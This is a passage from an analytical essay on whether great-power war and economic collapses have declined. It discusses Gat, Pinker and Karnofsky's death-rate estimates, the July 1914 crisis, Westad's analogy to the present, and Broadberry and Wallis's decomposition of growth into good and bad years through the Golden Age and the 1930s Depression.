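Gat's explanation is that peace became more profitable with industrialization, while war did not become more expensive relative to wealth. Before industry, wealth grew slowly and a rising population absorbed the gains, so the surest way for a ruler to get richer was to take from somebody else. Industry eventually raised wealth per person thirty- to fiftyfold, mostly through investment at home, and war interrupted that. Manufacturers also produced for sale, so a ruined neighbour was a lost customer. Where trade was open, a country could buy what it needed without governing the place it came from.

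The three long peaces are moderately good evidence that the risk of great-power war has fallen since about 1500. If the risk had been steady, long gaps between wars could have come at any point in the period, and the chance that the three longest would all come in the last two-fifths is about 0.4³, or 6 percent. The drop in the number of wars is further evidence. Both findings count against the idea that the decline began in 1945.

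But they don't show that industry caused it, and the timing fits poorly. In 1815, Britain was the only great power with much modern industry. Russia kept serfdom until 1861, and most Prussians and Austrians still worked on the land when the first long peace ended. Then, as factories and railways spread across the continent, the powers fought four wars in 17 years. Gat's comparison of Austria and Prussia makes democracy an unlikely cause, but both states belonged to the Concert, so the comparison can't separate the effect of industry from that of diplomacy.

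Gat says that nationalism often overrode the new economic logic. His explanation fits the wars that unified Italy and Germany, though not the Crimean War. It also makes the trend less reassuring, because nationalism persists.

### Fewer wars, but not fewer deaths

Steven Pinker traces the decline of violence back much further and includes murder, torture, slavery and corporal punishment along with war. The world wars are the obvious objection. According to *Has violence declined, when large-scale atrocities are systematically included?*, a blog post by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Pinker replies that earlier centuries had comparable atrocities that people have forgotten, and that the decades after 1945 were unusually peaceful. He also argues that the world wars could have been flukes. To the extent that they weren't, he attributes them to states' growing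 ability to raise large armies and to ideologies, such as fascism, that have since lost favour.

Karnofsky thought nobody had properly tested the claim about earlier centuries. Pinker's list of the worst events compares the Second World War, which lasted six years, with a slave trade that lasted about 1,200 years. Karnofsky instead took the hundred deadliest wars and atrocities from a reference book by Matthew White, spread each death toll evenly over the years it covered, and calculated a yearly death rate for each century, adjusted for world population.

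| Century | Deaths per 100,000 people per year | Largest single cause |
|---|---|---|
| 13th | 98.0 | Genghis Khan's conquests (90%) |
| 14th | 54.7 | Timur's conquests (56%) |
| 15th | 20.8 | Timur's conquests (29%) |
| 16th | 30.4 | Atlantic slave trade (30%) |
| 17th | 104.9 | Fall of the Ming dynasty (48%) |
| 18th | 33.3 | Famines in British India (34%) |
| 19th | 44.6 | Taiping Rebellion in China (36%) |
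| 20th | 81.1 | Second World War (33%) |

These figures show no clear trend. The two world wars and the regimes of Stalin and Mao together killed about 50 people per 100,000 per year, averaged over the twentieth century. That roughly equals the murder rate in the most violent countries today and is enough to cancel out the fall in European murder rates since the Middle Ages. Karnofsky first concluded that violence had probably declined overall. A later version, *Falling everyday violence, bigger wars and atrocities* on Cold Takes, left open whether rare catastrophes had offset the whole improvement.

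The estimates are uncertain. White once put the deaths from an eighth-century Chinese rebellion at 36 million and later cut the figure to 13 million. Under the earlier estimate, the eighth century would be the bloodiest of all.

Karnofsky's totals also include famines and slavery, so they test Pinker's broad claim rather than the Long Peace. They do show that peace among European powers can do little for people elsewhere. The worldwide rate was a third higher in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, and the nineteenth century's three largest entries were a Chinese civil war, famines in British India, and the Congo Free State, the Belgian king's private colony.

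Rutar (2024), in *Establishing an inverted U-shaped pattern of violence and war*, looks at conflict deaths alone. He agrees with Pinker that wars between great powers have become rarer over the past 500 years, but finds no lasting fall in the death rate from one century to the next. The highest 15-year average was 164 deaths per 100,000 people per year in the first half of the seventeenth century, 83 in the first half of the eighteenth and 68 in the first half of the nineteenth. It rose to 175 in the first half of the twentieth century, the highest in the series, although someone looking at the earlier figures in 1900 might well have concluded that war was dying out.

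### Were the world wars an exception?

Gat calls the world wars a "glaring Himalaya-size exception" and attributes them to the retreat from open trade. From the late nineteenth century, the great powers raised tariffs and competed for colonies, and it began to look as if each empire might close its markets to outsiders. In a closed world economy, a country needs territory to secure materials and customers, so conquest becomes profitable again.

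This explanation works better for the 1930s, when the empires did raise high trade barriers, than for 1914. Britain, the largest empire, still practised free trade when the First World War began. Britain was also Germany's biggest export market, and Germany was Russia's largest trading partner. German leaders may have feared being shut out of markets later, but extensive trade did not prevent the war in 1914, whatever effect trade has on the risk of war on average.

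Gat also argues that the world wars were not exceptionally deadly for the societies involved. Athens probably lost at least a quarter of its people in the Peloponnesian War, a larger share than Germany lost in both world wars combined. But this comparison leaves out how many societies suffered at once, and great-power war is dangerous largely because it draws in so many countries.

None of this refutes Gat's claim that industry made war less frequent, since he never said it made war impossible. But if great-power wars become a third as common and each kills three times as large a share of humanity, the average person is no safer. Industry helped make such wars rarer by giving states more to lose, and deadlier by giving them the means to arm, feed and transport armies of millions.

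Gat's account also brings the trend view closer to the institutional one. If industrial wealth keeps the peace only while markets stay open, peace depends on governments keeping them open, and Gat himself attributes much of the peace since 1945 to the institutions of free trade. On this reading, the world wars were an exception to the trend, but such wars could happen again if governments abandoned those institutions.

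### July 1914

Few people saw the war coming. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, later wrote that early in 1914 "the international sky seemed clearer than it had been", a remark that the historian Odd Arne Westad recalls in Foreign Affairs' *Trump, Xi, and the Specter of 1914* (2026). On 28 June, a Bosnian Serb nationalist killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. The main steps from there to a general war were these:

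- **5–6 July:** Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia, even if Russia intervened.
- **23 July:** Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum with a 48-hour deadline. Serbia accepted most of it.
- **26 July:** Grey proposed a conference of ambassadors in London, the Concert's usual method. Germany refused.
- **28 July:** Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia.
- **30 July:** Russia, which saw itself as Serbia's protector, ordered general mobilisation.
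- **1–4 August:** Germany declared war on Russia and then on France, and invaded Belgium. Britain, which had guaranteed Belgian neutrality, declared war on Germany.

Two alliance systems turned a Balkan war into a European one. Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy formed the Triple Alliance, and France, Russia and Britain formed the Triple Entente. According to EHNE, only the ties between Germany and Austria-Hungary and between France and Russia were militarily binding. Italy stayed neutral in 1914, and the British cabinet argued for days over whether to enter the war. Germany's treaty required it to help Austria-Hungary against a Russian attack but not to back an Austrian war on Serbia, and no treaty obliged Russia to defend Serbia. Germany and Russia both chose to get involved, and the binding alliances then left their partners much less choice.

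The alliances had also weakened the peace more gradually. Under the Concert, the powers formed a different coalition for each crisis, so opponents in one dispute might be partners in the next. Once they had joined permanent blocs, every dispute became a contest between the same two sides.

Mobilisation sped up the last week before the war. It meant calling up reservists, equipping them and sending them to the frontier by train, on timetables that staff officers had already prepared. Prussia had beaten France in 1870 partly by getting its army to the front by rail before the French were ready. *Blundering to Armageddon* recounts that both sides in 1914 knew whoever mobilised faster would have an advantage, and that this cut the time for diplomacy "to a minimum", in Westad's words.

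Germany had the tightest schedule. It expected to fight France and Russia together, so its generals planned to defeat France in about six weeks, while Russia was still assembling its forces. Each day Germany delayed after Russia began mobilising made the plan less likely to work. The plan also required German troops to seize the Belgian rail centre of Liège within days, so the army could hardly mobilise and then wait at the border for talks.

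Generals in several countries wrongly believed that the side that attacked first would win quickly. By the end of 1914, trenches, artillery and machine guns had brought the western front to a standstill, and railways had proved just as useful to defenders, who could bring up reserves by train while the attackers advanced on foot. Some people applied the same thinking to the longer term and decided that if war had to come, it had better come now. Westad calls this "even more terrifying" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Rising Threat of Great Power War and the Lessons of 1914*. German generals expected Russia to be too strong to beat by about 1917.

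### Railways or diplomats?

The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Timetable* (1969) that mobilisation plans had trapped the statesmen. The best-known evidence is an exchange on 1 August 1914, when Kaiser Wilhelm II briefly thought that Britain might keep France out of the war. He told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that this was impossible because the timetables had taken a year to prepare. After the war, a general from the army's railway section published a book arguing that it could have been done. The trains could have run east, but the army had prepared only for a campaign in the west, having stopped updating its eastern plan in 1913.

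The Balkan crisis of 1912 and 1913 also suggests that technology was not enough to cause a war. The railways and alliances were much the same as in 1914, and Austria-Hungary and Russia both reinforced their troops near their common border. But ambassadors met in London, and the two empires stood their forces down. In 1914, Austria-Hungary wanted a war with Serbia, Germany encouraged it, and no conference met.

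The crisis moved slowly at first. Austria-Hungary took almost four weeks after the assassination to issue its ultimatum, and prepared its demands largely in secret. Political decisions made war likely. Fast mobilisation mattered from late July, when it left only days to correct earlier mistakes and ensured that the war would be enormous once it started.

Historians still dispute how deliberate those decisions were. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany's leaders were willing to risk a European war, and perhaps wanted one, to dominate the continent. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility across several capitals whose leaders misjudged one another. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *A Rising Power & the Coming of a Great War* (2014) blames poor choices by the great powers' leaders and denies that forces beyond their control pushed them into the war.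 EHNE puts more weight on the spiral of alliances and mobilisations, arguing that the crisis would not have become a general war without it. *From World War I to Cold War II* suggests that the debate continues because, if the war was partly inadvertent, statesmen could make the same mistakes again.

These views are partly compatible. Austria-Hungary chose a local war and Germany accepted the risk of a larger one, but hardly anyone chose four years of slaughter. The crisis also supports the third step of the argument, that institutions can fail. The Concert's method was still available in July 1914. It had worked the year before, and Grey tried to use it again. It failed because one side would not attend a conference and the Concert had no way to compel it.

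### Westad's comparison with the present

In *The Coming Storm* (2026), Westad argues that the world now resembles the one that went to war in 1914. According to Publishers Weekly's review, the book compares China to a rising Germany, the United States to a declining Britain, and Russia to Austria-Hungary, an old empire trying to hold on. In a November 2026 interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, *Is 2026 the New 1914?*, Westad adds that the countries that gained most from globalisation have turned against it as others catch up, and that nationalism, populism and international terrorism have grown. He prefers the comparison with 1914 to one with the 1930s because the world has not recently been through a global depression or a war on the scale of 1914 to 1918. The main lesson he draws is to end small wars before they spread.

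Westad's point about speed holds up well, since missiles and automated systems could leave leaders minutes to decide, where those of 1914 had days. The analogy with 1914 as a whole is weaker. *Are We Back to 1914?*, a review in Law & Liberty, calls it muddled and only tangentially relevant to the present. Joseph Nye (2023) had already warned American strategists against familiar but misleading analogies. The parallel isn't new, either. Layne compared the United States and China to Britain and Germany in *The Shadow of the Past*, as the centenary of the First World War approached.

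A more specific problem is that the features Westad described were present for decades before they coincided with a war. Germany was already rising in 1890, and nationalism and globalisation were strong in 1900. In a passage quoted in *Are America and China Condemned to Repeat History?*, Westad compares the present to the whole period "from the late nineteenth century to 1914". From 1880 to 1914, one great-power war began, or two if Japan counts as a great power in 1904. That is a rate of 3 to 6 percent a year, which is a serious risk but not a sign that war is close. One or two wars are also too few to measure the rate well.

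The present also differs greatly from 1914. No government then had to fear losing its capital within an hour of declaring war. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Can the US and China Avoid the Mistakes of 1914?*, Westad accepts that international institutions and America's many alliances offer advantages that nobody had before 1914, provided that leaders put stability ahead of fear and resentment. The failure of Grey's conference proposal suggests that leaders may not meet that condition.

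## Eighteen economies since 1820: faster growth or fewer collapses?

Average incomes in rich countries have grown nearly twice as fast since 1950 as they did in the nineteenth century. The reason is that bad years have become much rarer and milder, while growth in a typical good year is lower than it was before 1870. Broadberry and Wallis (2025), in *Growing, Shrinking, and Long-Run Economic Performance*, use "shrinking" for a fall in a country's income per person from one year to the next, and argue that economists have neglected why some economies stopped shrinking. This question matters here because rules and alliances could plausibly prevent collapses even if they did nothing to speed up invention.

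### Good years and bad years

Broadberry and Wallis start from an identity, an equation that is true by definition:

*g* = (*f*₊ × *g*₊) + (*f*₋ × *g*₋)

Long-run growth (*g*) equals the share of years in which the economy grew (*f*₊) times its average growth in those years (*g*₊), plus the share of years in which it shrank (*f*₋) times its average growth in those years (*g*₋), which is negative. The calculation covers 14 European countries, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, using annual figures that the economist Angus Maddison compiled.

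| Period | Share of years shrinking | Growth in growing years | Growth in shrinking years | Contribution of growing | Contribution of shrinking | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 34% | 3.88% | −3.04% | 2.47 | −1.08 | 1.40% |
| 1870–1910 | 33% | 3.16% | −2.30% | 2.10 | −0.79 | 1.31% |
| 1910–1950 | 35% | 5.20% | −6.10% | 3.33 | −2.09 | 1.23% |
| 1950–2008 | 12% | 3.06% | −1.23% | 2.72 | −0.16 | 2.55% |

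(Multiplying the averages in the table gives slightly different contributions, probably because of rounding and averaging across countries.)

From 1820 to 1870, growing years added 2.47 percentage points to average annual growth and shrinking years subtracted 1.08, leaving about 1.4 percent a year, which doubles incomes in 50 years. From 1950 to 2008, growing years added 2.72 points and shrinking years subtracted 0.16, leaving about 2.55 percent, which doubles incomes in 28 years. Less shrinking accounted for about 0.9 points of the 1.15-point improvement. Broadberry and Wallis put its share at 79 percent and the share from growing years at 21 percent.

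That split depends a lot on the starting period. Measured from 1870–1910, the last period before the world wars, growth improved by 1.24 points, half from a larger contribution by good years and half from less shrinking. Measured from 1910–1950, less shrinking accounts for more than the whole improvement, because the contribution of growing fell. The 1870–1910 comparison seems fairest for judging the postwar order, since it leaves out both the world wars and the recovery from them.

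The share of years in which economies shrank is more striking, as it stayed at about a third for 130 years and then dropped to an eighth. The war statistics show no break this clean. The table also suggests that peace among the great powers was not enough to steady their economies, since the 18 economies shrank about as often during the long peace after 1871 as in any other decades before 1950.

Economic shrinking had begun to decline two centuries before the postwar institutions existed, although the decline then stalled. Broadberry and Wallis have annual estimates for Britain, the Netherlands, Italy and Spain that reach back to the Middle Ages, when these economies shrank in roughly half of all years. In Britain, average growth rose from 0.15 percent a year in 1700–1750 to 0.43 percent in 1750–1800, at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Growth in good years slowed from 2.85 to 2.47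 percent, but the average fall in bad years eased from 2.78 to 1.98 percent.

Some of the drop after 1950 may come from flaws in the data. Historians have to reconstruct nineteenth-century incomes from incomplete records, which often give more weight to harvests and factory output than to steadier activities such as retailing and domestic service. Errors in the estimates also make some years of near-zero growth look like years of decline. Both problems probably exaggerate how often economies shrank in the earlier period, though the errors would have to be very large to make an eighth of years look like a third.

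### Were economies calmer, faster or both?

The 79 percent could arise even if preventing slumps did not produce most of the extra growth. Suppose that yearly growth rates follow a bell curve. If their average is 1.4 percent and their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 4.2 points, growing years contribute 2.47 points to the average and shrinking years −1.07, almost exactly the real figures for 1820–1870. If the average is 2.55 percent and the standard deviation 2.3 points, the contributions are 2.71 and −0.16, which match 1950–2008 equally well.

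In this model, average annual growth rose by 1.15 percentage points, and the swings around the average became nearly half as large. The smaller swings added nothing to long-run growth, because booms became smaller by as much as slumps did. All the extra growth came from the higher average, which faster technical progress could have produced, yet the decomposition attributes 79 percent of the extra growth to less shrinking.

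Broadberry and Wallis reject technology as the main explanation because it should have raised growth in good years too, and growth in good years fell. That rules out a general rise in growth on its own, but not one that coincided with smaller swings. They also say that slumps shrank more than booms did, but an equal reduction in both fits these averages just as well. So both the higher average growth and the smaller swings need explaining, and they may have had different causes.

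The US economy became steadier without growing much faster. In Maddison's figures, it shrank in 35 percent of years between 1870 and 1910 and in 17 percent after 1950, but its long-run growth rose only from 1.77 to 2.04 percent. Average growth in the years when it grew fell from 4.30 to 2.77 percent, presumably partly because milder slumps were followed by smaller rebounds. Over the same periods, average growth in the 14 European countries more than doubled, from 1.23 to 2.70 percent.

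The steadiness of American growth is the best evidence against the idea that postwar institutions made rich countries grow faster. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, finds that income per person has grown at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. Jones's list of inventions from that period, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), includes electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet, none of which seems to have changed the long-run rate. The institutions founded after 1945 don't seem to have changed it either, since growth in the United States, their main sponsor, continued at about the old pace. Even the Great Depression had no lasting effect on the trend, which suggests that in the leading economy a slump mostly delays growth.

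One reasonable reply is that the institutions could have been necessary just to keep growth at 2 percent, as Conversable Economist says all the inventions may have been. A single country's history can't settle this, because nobody knows how the United States would have grown without these institutions. But the claim that they stopped growth from slowing is much harder to test than the claim that they raised it, and the American record directly supports neither.

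### Why did rich economies stop shrinking?

Rich and poor countries have differed in the same way since 1950. Broadberry and Wallis compared 142 countries up to 2011 and found that the richest grew in 84 percent of years and the poorest in 63 percent. Poor countries grew slightly faster in their good years, but in years when they shrank they lost more than 4 percent on average, compared with 2.3 percent for rich countries. Incomes rose by 2.83 percent a year in the richest group and 0.85 percent in the poorest, enough over 61 years to multiply them by about 5.5 and 1.7. The poorest countries' more frequent and deeper declines account for 64 percent of the gap in annual growth.

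The comparison is biased because it groups countries by their incomes in 2000, near the end of the period. A country whose economy collapsed in the 1980s was therefore more likely to end up in a poor group. Frequent slumps also evidently don't rule out rapid development, which doesn't fit the theory well. Countries with incomes between $5,000 and $20,000 shrank more often and more deeply than the richest ones, but grew about as fast over the whole period because they grew so much faster in good years.

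Broadberry and Wallis first consider four possible immediate causes of the long decline in shrinking, and conclude that none explains much of it. Three are long-run trends: the move out of farming, technical progress and demographic change. The fourth is stabilisation policy, in which governments use taxes and spending to smooth out booms and slumps.

- **Farming.** Bad harvests could cut British farm output by 10 or 20 percent in a year, so an economy with less farming should shrink less. Agriculture's share of British output fell from over 45 percent in 1381 to 22 percent in 1841. But giving the medieval economy the 1841 shares would have raised its output growth only from 0.16 to 0.18 percent a year.
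- **Technology.** British output growth rose from 0.60 percent a year in 1760–1780 to 2.40 percent in 1831–1873. Growth in total factor productivity, the output that a given amount of labour, skill and capital produces, rose only from 0.05 to 0.35 percent, or a sixth of the increase.
- **Population.** In the theory of Thomas Malthus, slower population growth should raise incomes. England's population instead grew rapidly after 1750, as its economy was escaping the old cycle of gains and losses, and growth slowed when birth rates began to fall in the 1870s.
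- **Stabilisation policy.** Studies of Britain from 1945 to 1974 found that changes in taxes and spending tended to make the economy less stable. Robin Matthews, a British economist, argued in 1968 that an investment boom had done more for full employment than budget policy.

The first three tests leave a serious gap in the evidence for the years after 1950. The farming and productivity figures end in the 1870s, some 80 years before shrinking fell from a third of years to an eighth, so they can't show whether the same trends mattered after that. Many Europeans were still farming around 1950, and productivity then grew much faster. The evidence on stabilisation covers the right period, but only deliberate budget changes in one country. Unemployment benefits that rise automatically in a slump, or central banks that lend to prevent bank failures, could have helped even if finance ministers usually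 mistimed those changes.

An earlier summary by Broadberry and Wallis listed war as the fourth factor instead of stabilisation policy. War explains the enormous swings of 1910 to 1950 well, but not the contrast between the peaceful decades before 1910 and those after 1950.

They look for the ultimate cause in institutions, but not mainly in those founded after 1945. They contrast "identity rules", which treat people differently depending on who they are, with impersonal rules that apply to everyone. A merchant whose licence depends on a minister's favour can lose it when the minister loses power. If many contracts depend on such connections, a change in who holds power can break them all at once, and the economy shrinks until people form new ones. Contracts made under impersonal rules survive such a change.

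Their evidence concerns how rulers lose office. Between 1875 and 2015, the 18 rich countries had 844 governments, of which 32, or 4 percent, ended irregularly, in events such as a coup, an assassination or a foreign invasion. Elsewhere, 640 of 2,565 did, or 25 percent. Of the 32 irregular endings, 15 were in Spain and Portugal, and others followed the German invasions after 1939. Decolonisation doesn't fully explain the gap between the groups, since the share outside the rich countries was 20 percent after 1960.

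The link from political to economic stability is weaker. When Broadberry and Wallis divided the world's countries into eight groups by income, political upheaval became steadily rarer from poor to rich, but economies shrank about equally often in the third through seventh groups. Only the richest group was much steadier. If orderly politics generally prevented slumps, economic stability should have improved more gradually with income. Slumps can also bring governments down, which may explain some of the correlation.

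The theory also has trouble explaining the timing. Britain had no irregular change of government in this period, but its economy shrank in 40 percent of years between 1870 and 1910, compared with 14 percent after 1950. The theory fits Germany, Austria and Italy better, since democracy collapsed there between the wars and returned under Allied control. Broadberry and Wallis admit that it isn't clear how institutions produce stability. Their work supports the view that institutions matter, but the ones they describe, such as equal treatment under the law and orderly succession, are mostly domestic and in many rich countries much older than 1945, so we can learn little from it about NATO or the postwar trade rules.

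### Western Europe's golden age

The faster average needs a narrower explanation, because most of the acceleration happened in Western Europe and was concentrated in a single generation. Crafts (2012), in *European Growth in the Age of Regional Economic Integration*, puts growth in income per person there at just over 4 percent a year from the early 1950s to the early 1970s, which economic historians call the Golden Age. At 4 percent a year, income per person reaches almost two and a half times its starting level in 23 years.

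Barry Eichengreen, an economic historian, has developed the main institutional account. It begins with a bargain between workers and employers. Workers hold back their wage demands, firms invest the extra profits, and the new machines eventually pay for higher wages. Both gain if they keep the bargain, but each has reason to break it. Firms can pay the profits to shareholders instead of investing them. And once a firm has bought its machines, its workers can demand the returns, which makes the firm reluctant to invest.

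Crafts (2018), in *The Golden Age of European Economic Growth*, notes that this second danger grows with the number of unions involved in the bargaining, since each can take a share of the profits. A binding contract removes the danger, and cooperation with a single union can too. This helps explain why national wage agreements might have been good for investment. Welfare benefits rewarded workers for wage restraint, and workers stood to lose them if the bargain broke down. Eichengreen and Iversen (1999), in *Institutions and Economic Performance*, add that centralised bargaining suited the mass production of the time.

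The system also relied on international arrangements. A firm would build a factory large enough to supply several countries only if it expected their borders to stay open to trade, so governments needed a way to reassure one another that they would keep them open. The Marshall Plan, the Bretton Woods monetary system and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947 all helped provide that reassurance.

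**The Marshall Plan** transferred some $13 billion from the United States to Western Europe between 1948 and 1951, or about 2 percent of the recipients' combined income. This was too little to explain the rise in their industrial output from 87 percent of its prewar level in 1947 to 135 percent in 1951, though the plan has often been credited with it. Even if governments had invested every dollar at a return of 15 percent, four years of aid would have raised output by only about 1.2 percent. De Long and Eichengreen, in *The Marshall Plan*, likewise conclude that the aid was too small to speed up recovery much by financing investment, repairing infrastructure or relieving shortages.

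The conditions attached to Marshall Plan aid may have mattered more than the money. According to a column in VoxEU, recipients had to open up to trade, restore free markets and lift wartime controls, while the aid let them pay for public investment without cutting welfare. The plan also supported centrist governments against communist parties and reconciled France and the Benelux countries to the revival of German industry, which Allied policy had held back until 1947. In a separate survey, *The Marshall Plan*, Crafts judges the direct effects "positive but modest" and says the indirect effects on policy may have been larger. The size of those indirect effects is uncertain because nobody can observe what these governments would have done without the money.

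West Germany is the hardest case for this view. Tamás Vonyó, an economic historian at Bocconi University, finds that macroeconomic policy mattered surprisingly little there and that the country came out of the war with more machinery and skill than before. Bombing had destroyed much urban housing, leaving workers stranded in the countryside while city factories lacked labour. Rebuilding the cities brought workers and factories back together. Still, the recovery depended on the Allies' political decision to let German industry revive.

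**The Bretton Woods system** took its name from the New Hampshire resort where 44 governments agreed on it in July 1944. Member countries fixed their currencies against the dollar, and the United States promised to exchange other governments' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. The new International Monetary Fund lent to members that ran short of foreign currency, so they wouldn't have to block imports. A country with lasting difficulties could change its exchange rate.

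The Bretton Woods system came into full operation too late to explain the start of the Golden Age. Most Western European currencies became freely convertible for trade only at the end of 1958. Until then, the European Payments Union settled much of the trade between its members. Each month it offset what each member owed the others against what they owed it, so a country could use a surplus with France to cover a deficit with West Germany. The system had been in full operation for less than 13 years when the dollar's link to gold ended in August 1971, and the major currencies were floating by March 1973.

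Openness to trade does seem to have had a substantial effect over a longer period. Crafts (2011), in *European Growth Prospects*, cites an estimate that European Union incomes in 2000 were 26 percent higher than they would have been if integration had stayed at its 1950 level. That is slightly less than half a percentage point a year over fifty years, which is a large benefit from trade rules but a small part of 4 percent annual growth.

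Spain comes close to being a test of what happened without these arrangements. It was a dictatorship and took no part in the Marshall Plan or the Payments Union. In 1959 it liberalised its economy and joined the organisation that had administered Marshall aid. Crafts (2018) reports that the reform raised Spanish growth by one percentage point a year for the next decade and a half. This supports the claim that openness mattered, but also shows that a country could open up later without the original aid or democracy. From 1950 to 2008, Spain grew by 3.8 percent a year, faster than Britain, the Netherlands or Italy, having started much poorer.

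### Rebuilding and catching up

The main alternative to Eichengreen's account comes from the Hungarian economist Ferenc Jánossy, who argued in the 1960s that the postwar miracles were recoveries. In his theory, the skills of a country's workforce determine the path its output can follow. War pushes output far below that path, but most of the skills survive, so the economy can grow very fast until it is back where it would have been without the war. This fast growth can continue past the prewar level of output, because the path has kept rising. Once output reaches the path, growth drops abruptly to its long-run rate.

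How much growth this can explain depends on how steep the path is. Suppose a country regained its 1938 output in 1950 and its old path in 1973. If the path rises by 2 percent a year, growth from 1950 to 1973 has to average 3.1 percent. If it rises by 1.23 percent, the average for the 14 European countries between 1870 and 1910, growth has to average only 1.9 percent. For growth to average 4 percent, the path must rise by about 2.6 percent a year, about twice as fast as before 1914. Jánossy's theory allows for a steeper path if workers become more skilled, but then the steeper path itself needs explaining.

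The historical data support the same conclusion. In *Europe's Golden Age*, Crafts and Mills studied 17 countries from the late nineteenth century to 1989, allowing the trend to change at several dates. With one exception, Western European incomes ended up higher than the pre-1914 trend predicted. They attribute the exceptional growth from 1951 to 1973 to both reconstruction and catch-up, the adoption of methods that the United States already used.

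*Post-war reconstruction and the Golden Age of economic growth* (Vonyó, 2008) gives reconstruction a larger role. Earlier statistical work had mostly compared one average growth rate per country. Vonyó used panel data, which follow each country through several periods, to separate the effect of recovery from lasting differences between countries. In the core industrial countries, reconstruction accounted for most of the speed of growth in the 1950s and 1960s and most of the variation between countries. A growing labour force also helped a great deal. In poorer countries on the edge of the Western economy, rapid growth from the late 1950s came mainly from structural modernisation, such as the movement of workers from farms to industry.

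Other estimates also give reconstruction a large share. Crafts (2018) infers from work by Eichengreen and Albrecht Ritschl that it may account for as much as 3.5 percentage points of West Germany's 5.39 percent yearly productivity growth in the 1950s. Petros Milionis and Vonyó, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How much did World War II boost post-war growth?* (2016), calculate that without reconstruction, world growth from 1950 to 1975 would have been about 40 percent lower, and only slightly faster than in the following 25 years.

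Reconstruction is hard to separate from catch-up, however, because a country that the war had set back also had more American technology left to adopt. The dispute continues in *The Statistical Underestimation of Structural Modernisation in Europe's Postwar Golden Age* (Kelly 2025), a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics that defends the role of modernisation against the reconstruction thesis.

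Eastern Europe counts against the view that Western institutions were essential for fast growth. The VoxEU column describes a golden age of growth on both sides of the Iron Curtain, although the East had no Marshall aid, independent trade unions or place in the Western trading system. The column attributes the East's later lag behind the West less to socialism than to low investment and a shortage of workers. The populations of Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union fell by 10 to 20 percent between 1939 and 1950 through war, genocide and expulsion.

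But reconstruction creates only an opportunity for fast growth, and Europe had one after the First World War too. Then, shortages fed inflation and unrest, and the recovery ended in the Great Depression. After 1945, governments kept wartime controls long enough to clear the worst bottlenecks, then opened their markets with American support. This contrast is the best argument for Eichengreen's side. War damage and American technology can explain how fast Western Europe could grow, while institutions help to explain why it took the opportunity in 1950 and not in 1920. Crafts and Toniolo's *Post-war Growth* similarly treats catch-up as central to the Golden Age but not as automatic for countries that are behind.

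### The slowdown after 1973

The explanations make different predictions about how the Golden Age should have ended.

| Explanation | Why growth slowed | What one would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Countries had regained their long-run paths | A lasting slowdown, earliest in countries with the least to rebuild, even if every institution survived |
| Catch-up | Less American technology remained to adopt | A gradual slowdown, latest in the poorest countries, and none in the United States |
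| Institutions | Wage bargains and fixed exchange rates broke down or ceased to fit | A slowdown when and where the arrangements failed, and faster growth if governments repaired them |

The dates alone don't show which explanation is right, because the events were so close together. Bretton Woods collapsed between 1971 and 1973, oil prices roughly quadrupled in the following months, and by Vonyó's estimates reconstruction was complete in the core countries at about the same time. Western Europe later built a single market and a common currency, yet its growth never returned to 4 percent. This suggests that rapid growth had come mainly from a one-time gain from rebuilding and catching up, rather than from the institutions of the 1950s.

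Institutions may still have made the slowdown worse. Eichengreen and Iversen link the success of centralised wage bargaining to mass production, in which narrow pay differences between workers did little harm. By that reasoning, the same bargains could become a handicap when technology changed and firms needed to reward scarcer skills, even if nobody broke them. *European Economic Growth 1950-2005*, an overview by Crafts and Toniolo, dates the slowdown from 1973 to 1995 and concludes that sustained growth requires countries to keep adapting their institutions, which is often difficult. An order can therefore also fail because new technology makes its institutions less useful, without anyone attacking them.

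After rapid growth ended in 1973, rich economies still shrank less often than they had before 1950. In Broadberry and Wallis's figures, the average rich economy shrank in 12 percent of the years from 1950 to 2008, or about seven years. Even if all seven came after 1973, that would be only 20 percent of the later years, compared with a third of the years before 1950. So whatever made these economies steadier lasted beyond both postwar reconstruction and Bretton Woods, at least until the financial crisis of 2008.

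## The collapse of the 1930s and the later shocks that did not repeat it

Between 1929 and 1932, world output fell by about 15 percent and the volume of world trade by a quarter to a third. By the end of 1939, Britain and France were at war with Germany. People who fear that peace and prosperity could end together usually have this decade in mind. In their account, each step led to the next: banks failed, governments cut spending and raised tariffs, unemployment soared, voters turned to extremists, and the extremists rearmed and attacked. The evidence for the early steps is much better than the evidence for the last one.

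### From bank runs to trade blocs

American output was already falling when the stock market crashed in October 1929. By 1933 about 9,000 of the country's roughly 25,000 banks had failed. Deposits had no federal insurance, so a rumour could start a run, and each failure destroyed savings and cut off credit to sound firms. US output fell by about 26 percent in four years, and a quarter of the workforce was unemployed in 1933. The banking crisis reached central Europe in 1931. Austria's largest bank, the Creditanstalt, got into trouble in May, and Danat Bank, one of Germany's biggest, closed in July.

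The gold standard turned these failures into a worldwide slump. Each country promised to exchange its currency for a fixed amount of gold. When investors moved gold abroad, the central bank had to raise interest rates to attract it back, and the government had to cut spending or raise taxes to show that it would keep the promise. Both steps deepened the slump that had frightened the investors. Countries that gained gold, chiefly the United States and France, faced no matching pressure to expand credit and spending, so the system as a whole pushed prices down. Debts did not fall with prices, so they became harder to repay. In Germany, Chancellor Heinrich Brüning cut wages and benefits by emergency decree while registered unemployment climbed to six million.

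This link is well supported because countries left gold at different times. Britain left in September 1931, the United States in 1933 and France in 1936. In 1985, Barry Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs compared ten European countries and found that those that devalued early had regained more of their industrial output by 1935. Britain left because it was running out of reserves, which counts against the explanation that stronger economies left first.

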